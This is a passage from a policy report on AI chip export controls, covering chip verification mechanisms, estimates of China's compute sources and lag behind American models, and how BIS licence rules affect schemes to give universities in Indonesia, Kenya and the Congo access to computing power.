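Supporters also present chip checks as a way to export more. The Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025) says they could allow more flexible controls and "larger shipments" to partner countries. The June 2026 text requires only recommendations on this, so it doesn't guarantee any buyer a licence. The table lists what each mechanism might make acceptable if it proved reliable.

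| Mechanism | Readiness in 2026 | Chips already sold? | What an exporter might approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | In use | Yes, if the owner installs the software | Orders from countries with a high risk of smuggling |
| Expiring licence | Not on Nvidia's chips | Mostly no | Large clusters that a host government might seize |
| Linking limit | Needs modified equipment and inspectors | Yes | Chips for running models but not training them |
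| Repeating recorded jobs | Needs a trusted place to repeat them | Yes | Large rentals for agreed work |
| Classifying workloads | Possible, but unproven against deception | Yes | Large rentals to customers with little reason to cheat |
| FlexHEG | Research design | Possibly | Sales to a rival under an international agreement |

Location checks could make the most difference soon. BIS requires licences even for small Malaysian orders because it worries that the chips will leave the country. With a reliable location check, BIS could let small orders through without a licence as long as the chips kept responding to it. The same check would be a poor reason to approve a sale of 10,000 chips to a Malaysian cloud company, which could rent them to prohibited customers without moving them. That sale would also require checks on the company's customers and, if they rented enough chips, on what they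 used them for.

China is the hardest case. A location check on an H200 sold there legally would confirm only that the chip was in China, but the American concern is whether the Chinese military can use it. Finding that out would require workload checks or FlexHEG, and China would have to let American or international inspectors into its data centres.

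## Do chip controls reduce the danger, or only delay and move it?

Chip controls can make some developers reach a capability later than others, but they cannot remove it from the world. How much this improves safety depends on how long the delay lasts and whether anyone uses the time to prepare.

### How much time a chip advantage buys

Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of such improvements. The access effect is that more people can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a better model, which also helps whoever has the biggest budget. The developers with the most chips therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones,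 and others reach them later.

Suppose three developers have 160,000, 10,000 and 625 H100s, a 16-fold gap at each step. Suppose also that none of them buys more, and that the computing power needed for a given capability falls 10-fold a year, Epoch AI's best guess for the rate.

| Developer's H100s | Can train today's best model | What the largest developer can train by then |
|---|---|---|
| 160,000 | Now | Today's best model |
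| 10,000 | In 14 months | A model that would take 2.6 million H100s today |
| 625 | In 29 months | A model that would take 41 million H100s today |

The formula behind the second column is:

lead in years = ln(leader's chips / follower's chips) / ln(annual fall in requirement)

If algorithmic progress cuts the computing needed for a given capability 10-fold a year, a developer with one-sixteenth of the leader's chips is ln 16 / ln 10, or 1.2 years, behind. The lead stays the same as long as the ratio of chips and the rate of progress do. If the follower doubles its chips by smuggling or renting, the lead shrinks by 3.6 months. Faster algorithmic progress shrinks it too. A 16-fold chip advantage gives a lead of 30 months if the computing needed falls 3-fold a year, but only 11 months if it falls 20-fold.

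Pilz and colleagues point out that real leaders also increase their spending faster than others and keep their best methods secret, which both lengthen their lead. But a follower can avoid training everything itself by downloading an open-weight model, stealing a closed one or learning from a stronger model's outputs (distillation).

Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026) reports an Institute for Progress estimate that, without distillation, America's roughly 16-fold advantage in training compute would give it a lead of about 13 months, close to the 14 months in the table. The institute puts the actual lead at about 6.5 months and thinks distillation accounts for the difference. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that three American security agencies accused Chinese developers in September 2026 of distilling American models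 on a large scale. Several leading Chinese developers deny that their progress depends on distillation.

A lead in AI is most useful when the leader can use its better models for defence, as in cybersecurity. Pilz and colleagues warn that this may not work in biology, where even an excellent protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a worse one. Once a widely available model is good enough for such an attack, the leader's further progress alone does not protect anyone.

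### How far behind are Chinese models?

China is the largest test of chip controls. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, every frontier model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind, using nine benchmarks that included two sets of unpublished tasks.

The estimated lag of Chinese AI models behind American ones depends on whether it is measured back from a Chinese release or forward from an American one. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), estimated that American models were as good as Kimi K3 about 4.4 to 5.3 months before Moonshot released it in July 2026. It also estimated that Chinese developers would take about nine months, with a range of 6.6 to 12.5, to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched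 in April 2026. The forward estimate is more relevant to how long a new capability will stay out of reach, but it relies on extrapolation. Both estimates are one person's work and use preliminary scores.

Some widely quoted figures suggest near parity between American and Chinese models. Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index, based on scores of 1,503 and 1,464 on Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers. A 39-point difference on this scale means that users prefer the American model in about 56% of comparisons. The 2.7% figure means little because the scale has no natural zero. Most users also don't ask for the hardest things a model can do.

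In October, Bloomberg Intelligence found a 3% gap on another benchmark, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and an Anthropic model scored 83.4, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. But when the best models are near the top of a test, a small difference in scores can correspond to several months of progress.

Rankings also depend on who released a model most recently. Kimi K3 was third on Artificial Analysis's index in July and ninth by September. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that in late November the best Chinese model scored 47 on that index and the best American one 65. However, Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method in ways that lowered Chinese scores. Tom's Hardware suggests that China's lag could grow to nine months as the United States restricts chip renting and American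 developers make distillation harder. The November rule can't have affected the quality of models already on sale that month, so its effect won't be clear until later models appear.

### Where China's computing power comes from

The lag would be better evidence about chip controls if Chinese developers had actually gone without American chips. ChinaTalk's estimate for 2026 suggests that they mostly didn't:

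| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Legally imported | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 100% |

A second ChinaTalk analysis, based on the work that Chinese AI companies do, also produced an estimate of about 2.8 million. Its author conceded that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

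About half of the total came from smuggling and renting. Another 13% or so came from chips such as the H800 and H20, which Nvidia designed to fall just within the American limits of the time. The short lag is therefore weak evidence that Chinese developers can manage without American technology, and may instead show that the controls had gaps.

Claims about particular models support the same conclusion but are harder to check. According to Singh, Will DePue claims from his own research that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group used Blackwell chips. American officials have said something similar about the first two. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reports that an unnamed official said DeepSeek had used Blackwells, probably in Inner Mongolia, but would not explain how the government knew. The government also says that Moonshot bought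 Blackwell systems and rented others abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. China's embassy called the accusations against Moonshot unfounded. The claims about MiniMax and Ant Group come only from DePue.

Chinese developers say they are short of chips. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, executives described American computing infrastructure as ten to a hundred times larger than China's, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a Chinese company less than a 20% chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years. Tang Jie of Z.ai thought the gap might be widening, while Yao Shunyu of Tencent thought catching up in three to five years was realistic. These statements are more credible than most about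 shortages, because a company raising money, as Z.ai was that month, has little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses.

### Chinese-made chips

Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, almost twice as many as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Together they will have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, nearly as much as all the Chinese-made chips in ChinaTalk's estimate. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100s. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast on 8-bit numbers as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

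Memory limits this output. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips will use high-bandwidth memory made in China. About 750,000 will use slower memory, and most of the rest depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled before controls tightened. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up that stockpile in 2026.

Huawei's AI chips are better suited to running models than to training them. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that an Nvidia GB300 does the work of about three Huawei Ascend 950s when running a model, but eight to ten when training one. In a leaked conversation with investors, DeepSeek's founder said the company had received about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham thinks these could serve DeepSeek's current users and do much of the training that follows a model's main training run. SemiAnalysis reports that using Huawei chips delayed one of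 DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek still plans to train its V5 model mainly on the Ascend 950 in 2027.

Chinese chips can already support a large training run. Meituan, a food-delivery company, says that it trained a model called LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 of them. The model uses about 48 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights for each token and learned from 35 trillion tokens, so Cunningham estimates:

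6 × (48 × 10⁹) × (35 × 10¹²) = 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is half of GPT-4's total and a fiftieth of Grok 4's. Cunningham finds the account plausible, but nobody outside Meituan has verified it. The model also performs well below the frontier. By the same method, a run the size of Kimi K3's would take about 49 days on 50,000 Ascend 950s and about five days on the same number of GB300s.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. At 30% of peak speed, the rate Huawei has reported for one of its training runs, they could do 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. In theory, this exceeds the speculative estimate of the compute used to train Claude Opus 4. Under a complete ban on American chips, China could therefore still train models like those of 2025, but with only 7% of the capacity of the largest American site.

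### Training across scattered sites

If developers could train a frontier model on many small clusters, limits on cluster size would matter much less. The evidence so far is different for large sites with one owner than for small sites with many owners. Google said in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra, its best model at the time, across several of its own data centres. So a company with fast private links between its large sites can already train a frontier model across them.

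Training runs over the ordinary internet have been far smaller. In 2024, the American company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens, using computers on three continents. That took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly one eight-thousandth of the computation used to train Grok 4. Twenty H100s in one room could have done it in about three months. Others have probably trained larger models this way since, but they would have needed an enormous increase in computation to reach the frontier.

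China may be closer to the Google model. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* describes a research network that links 40 cities and claims that it achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. Introl sells data-centre services and repeats the figure without independently testing it. Even if the figure is right, linking sites adds no chips. It helps a developer that already has enough chips but not all at one site, and it would make evasion of site-level limits harder to detect.

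### Open-weight releases

An open-weight release is by far the easiest way around a chip shortage. Cunningham estimates that Moonshot used about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Kimi K3, which would take 7,700 H100s about 90 days. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so at 8 bits each it needs 2,800 GB of memory. Five servers with a total of 40 H100s can run it. The release reduced the number of chips needed to use this capability by a factor of almost 200. Algorithmic progress at 10-fold a year would take more than two years to achieve the same reduction.

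Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. Restricting developers' chips can lengthen this lag, because a developer that trains a model later also releases it later. Restricting the chips of people who download the models can do little to lengthen it. Since Chinese companies develop most of the leading open-weight models, controls on China probably delay everyone else's access to them. But a chip shortage may also encourage releases, since a company without enough chips to serve its customers has more to gain from letting them run the model themselves.

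### Do controls push buyers to rival suppliers?

Belfield accepts that denying chips to a country encourages it to build its own supply. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, which is critical of the controls, argues that the 2022 ban destroyed Chinese researchers' trust in American supply and led companies such as Baidu and Ant Group to train models on domestic chips. Once engineers have rewritten their software for Huawei's chips, they are less likely to return to Nvidia's. If Huawei then exports its chips, American conditions on resale, customer checks and location reports will not apply.

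The main reply is that Huawei has few AI chips to export. It doesn't publish its AI chip exports, but its output limits them. Exporting a tenth of its 2026 production would supply 88,000 H100-equivalents, fewer than the United States approved for G42 alone, and would leave Chinese buyers without those chips. Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026), and orders within China are driving the growth. Without foreign memory, Huawei would also fall further behind Nvidia by 2028.

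The Council on Foreign Relations claims that even if Huawei increased its output a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia. But on Epoch AI's figures, that increase would take Huawei well past Nvidia. The Council's argument about the H200 is better. Three million H200s would more than double ChinaTalk's estimate of China's computing power, and Chinese companies could use them to build data centres in other countries. Selling American chips to China could therefore create a rival supplier sooner than withholding them would.

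The reply works for large clusters, at least until 2028. It is weaker for small ones, because a ministry that wants 1,000 chips needs less than 0.1% of Huawei's annual production. A country can also rent chips from a Chinese cloud company without importing any. Strict American conditions are therefore most likely to lose customers on small orders, where they also prevent the least harm.

### Slowing a rival state

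Chip controls have probably slowed China, but nobody can say by how much. It is impossible to observe how China would have progressed with free access to chips, and distillation, talent and spending also affect the lag. If the controls have halved the computing power that Chinese developers would otherwise have, then by the formula above they have added roughly three to eight months to the lag, depending on the rate of algorithmic progress. Distillation would cancel some of that.

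Chip controls have a more certain effect on how much AI China can run than on how good its best model is. Even if that model equaled the American ones, China would have about an eighth of the world's AI chips to run it on, so it could use fewer copies than the United States for research, cyberattacks or military planning. Smuggling and renting chips reduce the American advantage but don't remove it.

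*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, argues that the controls failed, since DeepSeek built strong models anyway, and that they ruined the chances of a joint approach to AI safety. The first claim is doubtful because DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. The second is more serious because, if the controls make each government more suspicious, they could intensify the race that makes developers neglect safety.

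A lead also helps safety only if developers use it to proceed more carefully. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that democracies can slow their own AI development only by as much as they are ahead, so a larger lead gives more room for caution. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. If American developers use the extra months to move faster, slowing China makes America relatively stronger but gives safety researchers no more time.

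### Denying small groups

The evidence that chip controls keep dangerous capabilities from small groups is poor. These groups rarely train large models, so the controls affect them mainly by changing which models others release. According to NIST, Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The best American models completed the attack in six or seven of ten attempts, but their developers can still block such requests.

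Chip controls also do little about specialised models that need very little compute to train. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train. One H100 could do that much computation in three days.

### Keeping development observable

Export controls do not by themselves show who is developing which AI systems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that they depend on someone being able to verify how buyers use chips, detect diversion and stop restricted users from getting the same computing power through the cloud, but provide none of these abilities. ChinaTalk's range of 1.8 to 4.8 million H100-equivalents shows how little outsiders know after four years of controls. Satellite images can reveal a site as large as Horinger, but not which models its owner is training there.

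Controls can make development harder to observe. The American official who accused DeepSeek of using Blackwell chips expected it to remove technical signs of them from its model, which it would have no reason to do if the chips were legal. If the November limit on renting pushes Chinese developers from rented Nvidia chips to Huawei's, it will slow them but also reduce what American companies and officials can find out about their work. DeepSeek's plan to train V5 mainly on Huawei's Ascend chips would have that effect.

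## What do chip controls mean for schemes to share AI's benefits?

American law allows most poor countries to buy AI chips, but they usually lack the money and electricity to buy and run them. The controls mainly affect schemes in a few places, including Indonesia and several countries at war. There, donors can give people access to a model or a rented chip much more easily than they can give them chips to own, so the supplier can withdraw the help that people receive.

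### Why share AI, and what to share

Dennis and colleagues find three motives behind calls for benefit sharing: economic growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination, and the geopolitical interests of the states that lead in AI.

One argument for sharing AI's benefits is that economic growth could reduce extreme poverty. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and at the current rate of improvement 590 million still would in 2030. AI could raise productivity in poor countries, but automation could also harm them by reducing the advantage many have in cheap labour. Dennis and colleagues accept that the market may spread much of the gain without a sharing scheme, since software is easier to distribute than machinery.

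Self-determination means a country can develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs. Without it, a country could face political demands from the state that controls the models it uses. Some Indigenous peoples also claim self-determination, as in the Māori campaign for control of data about their people and lands.

The leading states may share AI to win customers, to gain support for their export controls, or in return for safety commitments. Sharing can also protect the state that shares. The United States gives satellite-tracking data to other governments, including China's, to prevent collisions in orbit. Sharing tools that detect epidemics or find software flaws could similarly benefit both sides.

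A donor can share the resources for developing AI (computing power, data, training and technical knowledge), access to finished systems, or money from AI companies' profits and taxes. The best choice depends on the motive. Cheap access to a good model may do most for growth, but it does little for self-determination. A state that wants influence has reason to prefer help it can withdraw. In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) try to combine these aims with safety by pairing redistribution and technology transfer with limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities.

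### Schemes so far

India has one of the largest national schemes. Its IndiaAI Mission offers researchers and start-ups about 38,000 GPUs at around 65 rupees (well under a dollar) an hour each. Private companies own the chips and the government pays part of the price. The European Union's AI Factories give researchers and small companies across the region time on publicly owned supercomputers.

Africa's best-known project is commercial. In 2025, Cassava Technologies announced plans to install about 12,000 Nvidia GPUs in South Africa, Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) lists only one of those five countries, Egypt, among the places to which exports need an American licence. The list includes nine of Africa's 54 countries, though BIS may have changed it since then.

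The United Nations has made more progress on proposals than on funding. The AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 ended with a declaration endorsed by more than 80 countries and international organisations. It included a voluntary charter on wider access to basic AI resources, which obliges nobody to supply chips or money. At the same summit, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a $3 billion global fund to pay for skills, data and computing power in developing countries. At the price in Malaysia's import records, $3 billion would buy about 67,000 GB300s, leaving nothing for buildings, power or staff. Together they would have the computing power of roughly 227,000 H100s, or just over 1% of the world total at the end of 2025.

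The United States and China both present their schemes as development aid and use them to compete. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China named "shared benefits" as a principle and promised help with infrastructure. In 2024, the Biden administration launched a partnership with $100 million for training and wider access to AI. The Trump administration prefers sales. Under a July 2025 executive order, the Commerce Department invites groups of companies to offer foreign buyers complete AI systems, from chips and data-centre equipment to models and applications. The government can support approved offers with loans and guarantees.

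The American programme fits the November 2026 rule better than it first appears. The licence requirement for Indonesia exempts recipients headquartered in the United States, although monthly reports are still required. An American cloud company can therefore install and run a complete system in Jakarta without waiting for a licence decision, while an Indonesian university that wants to own the same chips has to wait for one.

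### Five forms compared

Suppose a fund wants to give universities access to 1,000 H100s. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the servers would cost about $18 million. They would draw about 1.6 megawatts with cooling, so the electricity would cost around $1.7 million a year at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. Renting the same number of chips at an assumed $2 an hour each would cost $17.5 million a year.

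The fund could also pay for access to a model. If half a million students each used 10,000 tokens a day (about 7,300 words), they would use 5 billion tokens a day in total. GLM-5.2 cost about $46 per 100 million tokens in AISI's hacking tests, and at that price the students' use would cost $2,300 a day, or $840,000 a year. Ordinary use may cost several times more, because the test price may reflect the discount an agent can get on text it rereads, but the total would still be far less than the cost of 1,000 chips.

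The next table compares these options with two others, a regional centre that several countries share and a gift of cash.

| Form | Can the supplier withdraw it? | Can the supplier see its use? | Exposure to diversion | Recipient's control | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donated chips | No, apart from repairs and updates | Barely | High, especially at many small sites | High | $18 million, plus power, buildings and staff |
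| Pooled regional centre | Partly, through the operator | The operator can | Medium, with one site to inspect | Shared with other members | Similar, but members share one building and staff |
| Cloud credits | Yes | Partly: customers, chips and traffic | No hardware to steal, but users can resell access | Medium: they choose the software and models | $17.5 million a year at full use |
| Model access | Yes | Yes, if the provider keeps records | No hardware to steal, but users can resell accounts | Low | About $1 million a year, or a few times more |
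| Cash | Only future payments | Only through audits | None until the recipient buys chips | Highest | Whatever the donor chooses |

Owning chips is cheaper than renting them only if they are used enough. Over four years, the servers and electricity for 1,000 chips would cost about $25 million, compared with $70 million for renting that many around the clock. But a university that rents can pay for only the hours it needs, so on these figures owning is cheaper only if the chips are busy more than about 35% of the time. The true threshold is higher, because an owner also has to pay for a building and engineers, and because rental prices tend to fall as newer chips arrive. A pooled centre can keep its chips busier than a single university could, since its members need them at different times.

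Cash looks like the simplest option, and a country that needs teachers or power lines more than AI can spend it on those. But cash doesn't avoid the chip controls, because a university that uses it to buy H100s needs whatever licence the donor would have needed to donate them.

### Safety for the supplier, dependence for the recipient

A supplier feels safest when it can see what the recipient is doing and stop it. Giving the recipient access to a model allows both, and the supplier does not have to send the weights abroad. It can also offer an older or more specialised model, or limit how many copies run at once.

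The same features leave the recipient exposed. A provider can use its power to cut off hackers against a health service too, and a foreign company may be able to see from its records what a country's doctors and civil servants are working on. Dennis and colleagues warn that a sudden withdrawal can leave a country worse off than if it had never received the help, because the country will have planned around having it. For example, a ministry that has dismissed its translators can't rehire them quickly.

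Conditions attached to the help can have a similar effect even if the help continues. Dennis and colleagues give the examples of banning recipients from developing competing models and requiring them to use only the supplier's cloud service. They point to the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, a scheme for funding emissions cuts in poorer countries, where restrictive terms on intellectual property made it hard for recipients to adapt the technology they received.

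In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) doubt that the leading states will give up much control voluntarily. They compare AI with global health, where poorer countries have supplied genetic material for research but seldom received a fair share of the resulting products. They suggest that countries with bargaining power should negotiate on others' behalf. Their main candidate is India, which was OpenAI's second-largest market in 2025 and where American companies want to grow. Such negotiations might improve the terms for India without doing much for countries with fewer customers to offer.

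Contracts can reduce the conflict. A fund could pay for credits several years ahead, require a year's notice before a provider withdraws, and use software that runs on more than one company's cloud. None of this would bind the US government, which can change the export rules overnight, as it did in November 2026. Donated chips are safer from such changes, but they are also the easiest form of aid for a dishonest official to sell.

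### Poor countries on the arms-embargo list

The strictest controls apply to the D:5 countries, which the United States groups together because it restricts arms sales to them. Mondaq's list from October 2023 had 23 countries, nine of which the World Bank classified as low-income: Afghanistan, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, North Korea, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan and Syria. Nearly 300 million people live in those nine. BIS has since revised the list, which now has 22 countries, so some of these names may be out of date.

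China is the main target of the chip rules, but most of these nine countries are on the list because of wars or repression unrelated to chip smuggling. In one respect, the rules now treat them more strictly than China. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), BIS reviews applications to send certain less powerful AI chips to China and Macau case by case, but applies a presumption of denial to all other applications for D:5 countries. A Chinese company therefore has a better chance of getting a licence for H200s than a Congolese university does.

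This difference makes little sense as a way to slow China, but there are other reasons for caution. By the earlier estimate, about 90 H100s could monitor the messages of a population the size of Sudan's. A thousand chips in a university there could be very useful to a government or militia that seized them. A better rule would let BIS weigh that danger for each applicant, as it already does for China.

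Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the controls also apply to organisations headquartered in restricted countries when they operate abroad. A Congolese university therefore couldn't avoid them by keeping its own servers in Nairobi.

Most low-income countries face none of these restrictions. Malawi, Mozambique, Rwanda and Uganda, for example, were on neither the D:5 list nor the longer list of countries to which chip exports need a licence. The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule would have been stricter, capping the number of chips each could import.

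### A thousand H100s for universities

The fund's 1,000 H100s have an aggregate TPP of 15.8 million. Suppose the fund has no links to China and wants to help universities in Indonesia, Kenya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The table applies if Kenya is still outside the licence lists, the Congo is still a D:5 country, and BIS treats Congolese universities like companies.

| Form | Indonesia | Kenya | DR Congo | Main remaining risk |
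|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donated chips | Licence, with case-by-case review | No licence | Licence, with a presumption of denial | Resale of the chips |
| Pooled regional centre | No licence if the centre is in the Philippines, for example | No licence | No licence if the centre is in Kenya and Congolese use stays low enough | The operator takes on prohibited customers |
| Cloud credits | No licence | No licence | Licence above 757 H100s at one centre outside the United States | Resale of access |
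| Model access | No licence | No licence | No licence at likely levels of use | Misuse, or loss of access |
| Cash | No licence until the university buys chips | No licence | No licence until the university buys chips | Corruption, or purchases from smugglers |

**Indonesia.** The 2025 allowance for small orders would have covered the whole gift, but Holland & Knight confirm that the November rule removed that allowance. BIS's decision will now depend partly on the Indonesian government's record on export control, which a university can do little to change.

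Indonesia also suffers from suspicions about companies operating there. The Business Times' *Indonesia assesses impact of new US chip controls on data centre investment* (2026) relays a report that Indonesian police searched the local office of Megaspeed at the FBI's request and found server racks but no GPUs. The police confirmed the request but denied carrying out a search. In CNA's *US AI chip export curbs*, Habib Abiyan Dzakwan, a researcher in Jakarta, suggests that Indonesia should use its import data to work out how many AI chips have arrived, which industries use them and which data centres run them. This information would help honest applicants as well as investigators.

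Delay may harm the universities more than an eventual refusal would. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, expects "delays of months" for new projects, according to CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*. He adds that lenders hold back money when the chips' delivery date is unknown. At the current growth rate of the world's AI computing power, a cluster that arrives six months late makes up a 38% smaller share of the total than it would have if it had arrived on time.

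Hendrichs expects the rule to be harder on research institutes and national AI projects that want to own chips than on customers who rent from American cloud companies. The fund could therefore give Indonesian universities cloud credits instead of chips. The limit on renting doesn't apply to the universities, so they could use all 1,000 chips in Japan, or in an American company's data centre in Jakarta.

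The fund can ship the chips to Kenya without a licence, but its supplier still has to find out who will use them. A university could make this easy by giving accounts only to its own staff and students. This could become harder later, because the university would have a financial reason to rent out chips. Electricity alone costs $1.7 million a year, and renting half of the chips to outsiders at $2 an hour each could earn almost $9 million a year. Renting 758 or more to Chinese companies would need a licence under the new rule, and BIS says the older rule applies if one such company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power.

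Kenya could also lose its exemption, because the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the group that includes Indonesia. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, the policy researcher Ryan Fedasiuk calls the choice of five countries an initial step and suggests Washington may look at other markets later. A fund that plans to deliver the chips over several years should allow for this possibility.

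**The Democratic Republic of the Congo.** BIS would probably refuse a licence for donated chips, so credits are more promising. The fund could rent 500 H100s at each of two unconnected data centres outside the United States. That is 7.9 million TPP at each, which is under the limit of 12 million. The limit seems to apply to all covered customers together, so the fund should avoid a centre that already has many Chinese customers. If Chinese companies were using 600 H100s at a centre, only 157 would be left for all other customers from D:5 countries. The fund could also rent the chips inside the United States, where the rule doesn't obviously apply.

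A regional centre could serve Congolese universities too. Three of the East African Community's eight members (the Congo, Somalia and South Sudan) were on Mondaq's D:5 list. If a centre in Nairobi divided 1,000 H100s equally among the members, universities in those three countries would share 375, or 5.9 million TPP. The centre could grow to about 2,000 H100s before their share reached the limit. Its operator would need to cap their use at all times, because the limit applies to the computing power they can access, and letting them use the whole centre at night would exceed it. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the capacity that serves such customers.

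Model access raises the fewest legal problems. Serving a trillion-weight model to the half a million students in the earlier calculation would take about 290 H100s, well below the limit even if the whole service ran from one foreign data centre. AI companies also exclude some countries themselves. Dennis and colleagues found that, as of January 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all excluded North Korea and Syria but none of the other seven low-income countries named above, so a student in Kinshasa could use ChatGPT even though her university would struggle to get a licence for a single server.

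The November rule also removed the export control on the weights of advanced closed models, according to the National Law Review. A developer could now put a copy of its model in a partner country's data centre without a licence for the weights, although most would still hesitate because of the risk of theft.

A thousand diverted chips would add almost nothing to China's computing power, so the supplier has little at stake in any single scheme of this size. It would have more at stake if a hundred funds ran similar schemes with equally weak checks.

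### Are universities "companies"?

In most law firms' summaries, the limit on renting applies to "companies" with headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. A public university isn't a company in the ordinary sense, so the fund might argue that it can rent as many chips as it likes for Congolese students. Relying on that argument would be unwise, because Jones Day describe the covered customers as "entities", which plainly includes universities, and Holland & Knight use both words.

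This argument is weaker under the older rule on chips "for an entity" based in a D:5 country. That rule depends on the user's share of a data centre's computing power and has no 12-million-TPP threshold. A small centre that served only the University of Kinshasa would therefore probably need a licence, whatever "companies" means in the new rule. If ten universities shared the centre equally, none would use more than half of its computing power, and it is unclear whether BIS would count them together.

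A cautious cloud company will treat universities as covered until BIS clarifies whether they are, because it could lose its supply of chips if it guessed wrong. Anyone can ask BIS to clarify this in the public comments on the rule. An explicit exemption for universities would help schemes like this one, but BIS would have to stop companies and armies from using universities as a front.

### When does a country need its own chips?

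Most people who use AI rely on chips located elsewhere. A farmer asking about a crop disease or a nurse translating for a patient needs only a charged phone and a signal. Text uses very little data. At four bytes per token, a student who uses 10,000 tokens a day transfers 40 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph.

About 2.2 billion people were still offline in 2025, and only about a fifth of people in the Congo have electricity. Dennis and colleagues consider basic digital infrastructure one of the most promising and least risky forms of benefit sharing. It can also compete with chips for power. With cooling, 1,000 H100s would use about 14 gigawatt-hours a year, enough to give 140,000 people 100 kilowatt-hours each for lights, phones and a fan. Where the grid is that weak, a fund whose main goal is growth should usually pay for connections and model access before chips.

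Governments that want local chips have other aims as well. Meutya Hafid, Indonesia's communications minister, defended her country's purchases by saying that they raise national productivity and comply with international law, according to The Jakarta Post's *RI defends position, ready to discuss US chip curbs* (2026). She also said Indonesia is a friend of the United States and has always been non-aligned. A country in that position has good reason not to let one foreign power decide whether its computers work. Wiaterek and Snoeij likewise find that poorer countries stress control over AI and want their own AI industries, whereas donors tend to focus on access.

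There are also practical arguments for a country having its own chips rather than renting computing power abroad. A health ministry may be legally barred from sending patients' records overseas. Engineers learn to run a cluster through hands-on experience, so a country that only rents may never train any. Researchers working on a language that commercial developers neglect may need to fine-tune a model many times, which is easier when they aren't billed by the hour. A local model also keeps working if an undersea cable breaks.

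Some of these arguments are weaker than they sound. Fine-tuning works just as well on rented chips, unless the data can't leave the country. A country that owns chips still depends on foreign companies for spare parts, software updates and eventually replacements, and the replacements may need a licence that the first batch didn't. The argument about continuity is stronger, because a government that loses its foreign supplier keeps the chips it already has.

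But a country needs far fewer than 1,000 chips for continuity. Three servers with 24 H100s in total can run DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and they would cost about $430,000 at the price used above. A country could use a foreign company's model for everyday work, rent chips for occasional large projects, and keep a few servers at home for sensitive records and emergencies. The local model would be slower and somewhat less capable, and it couldn't serve everyone at once, but the country could decide which hospitals and ministries got access first.

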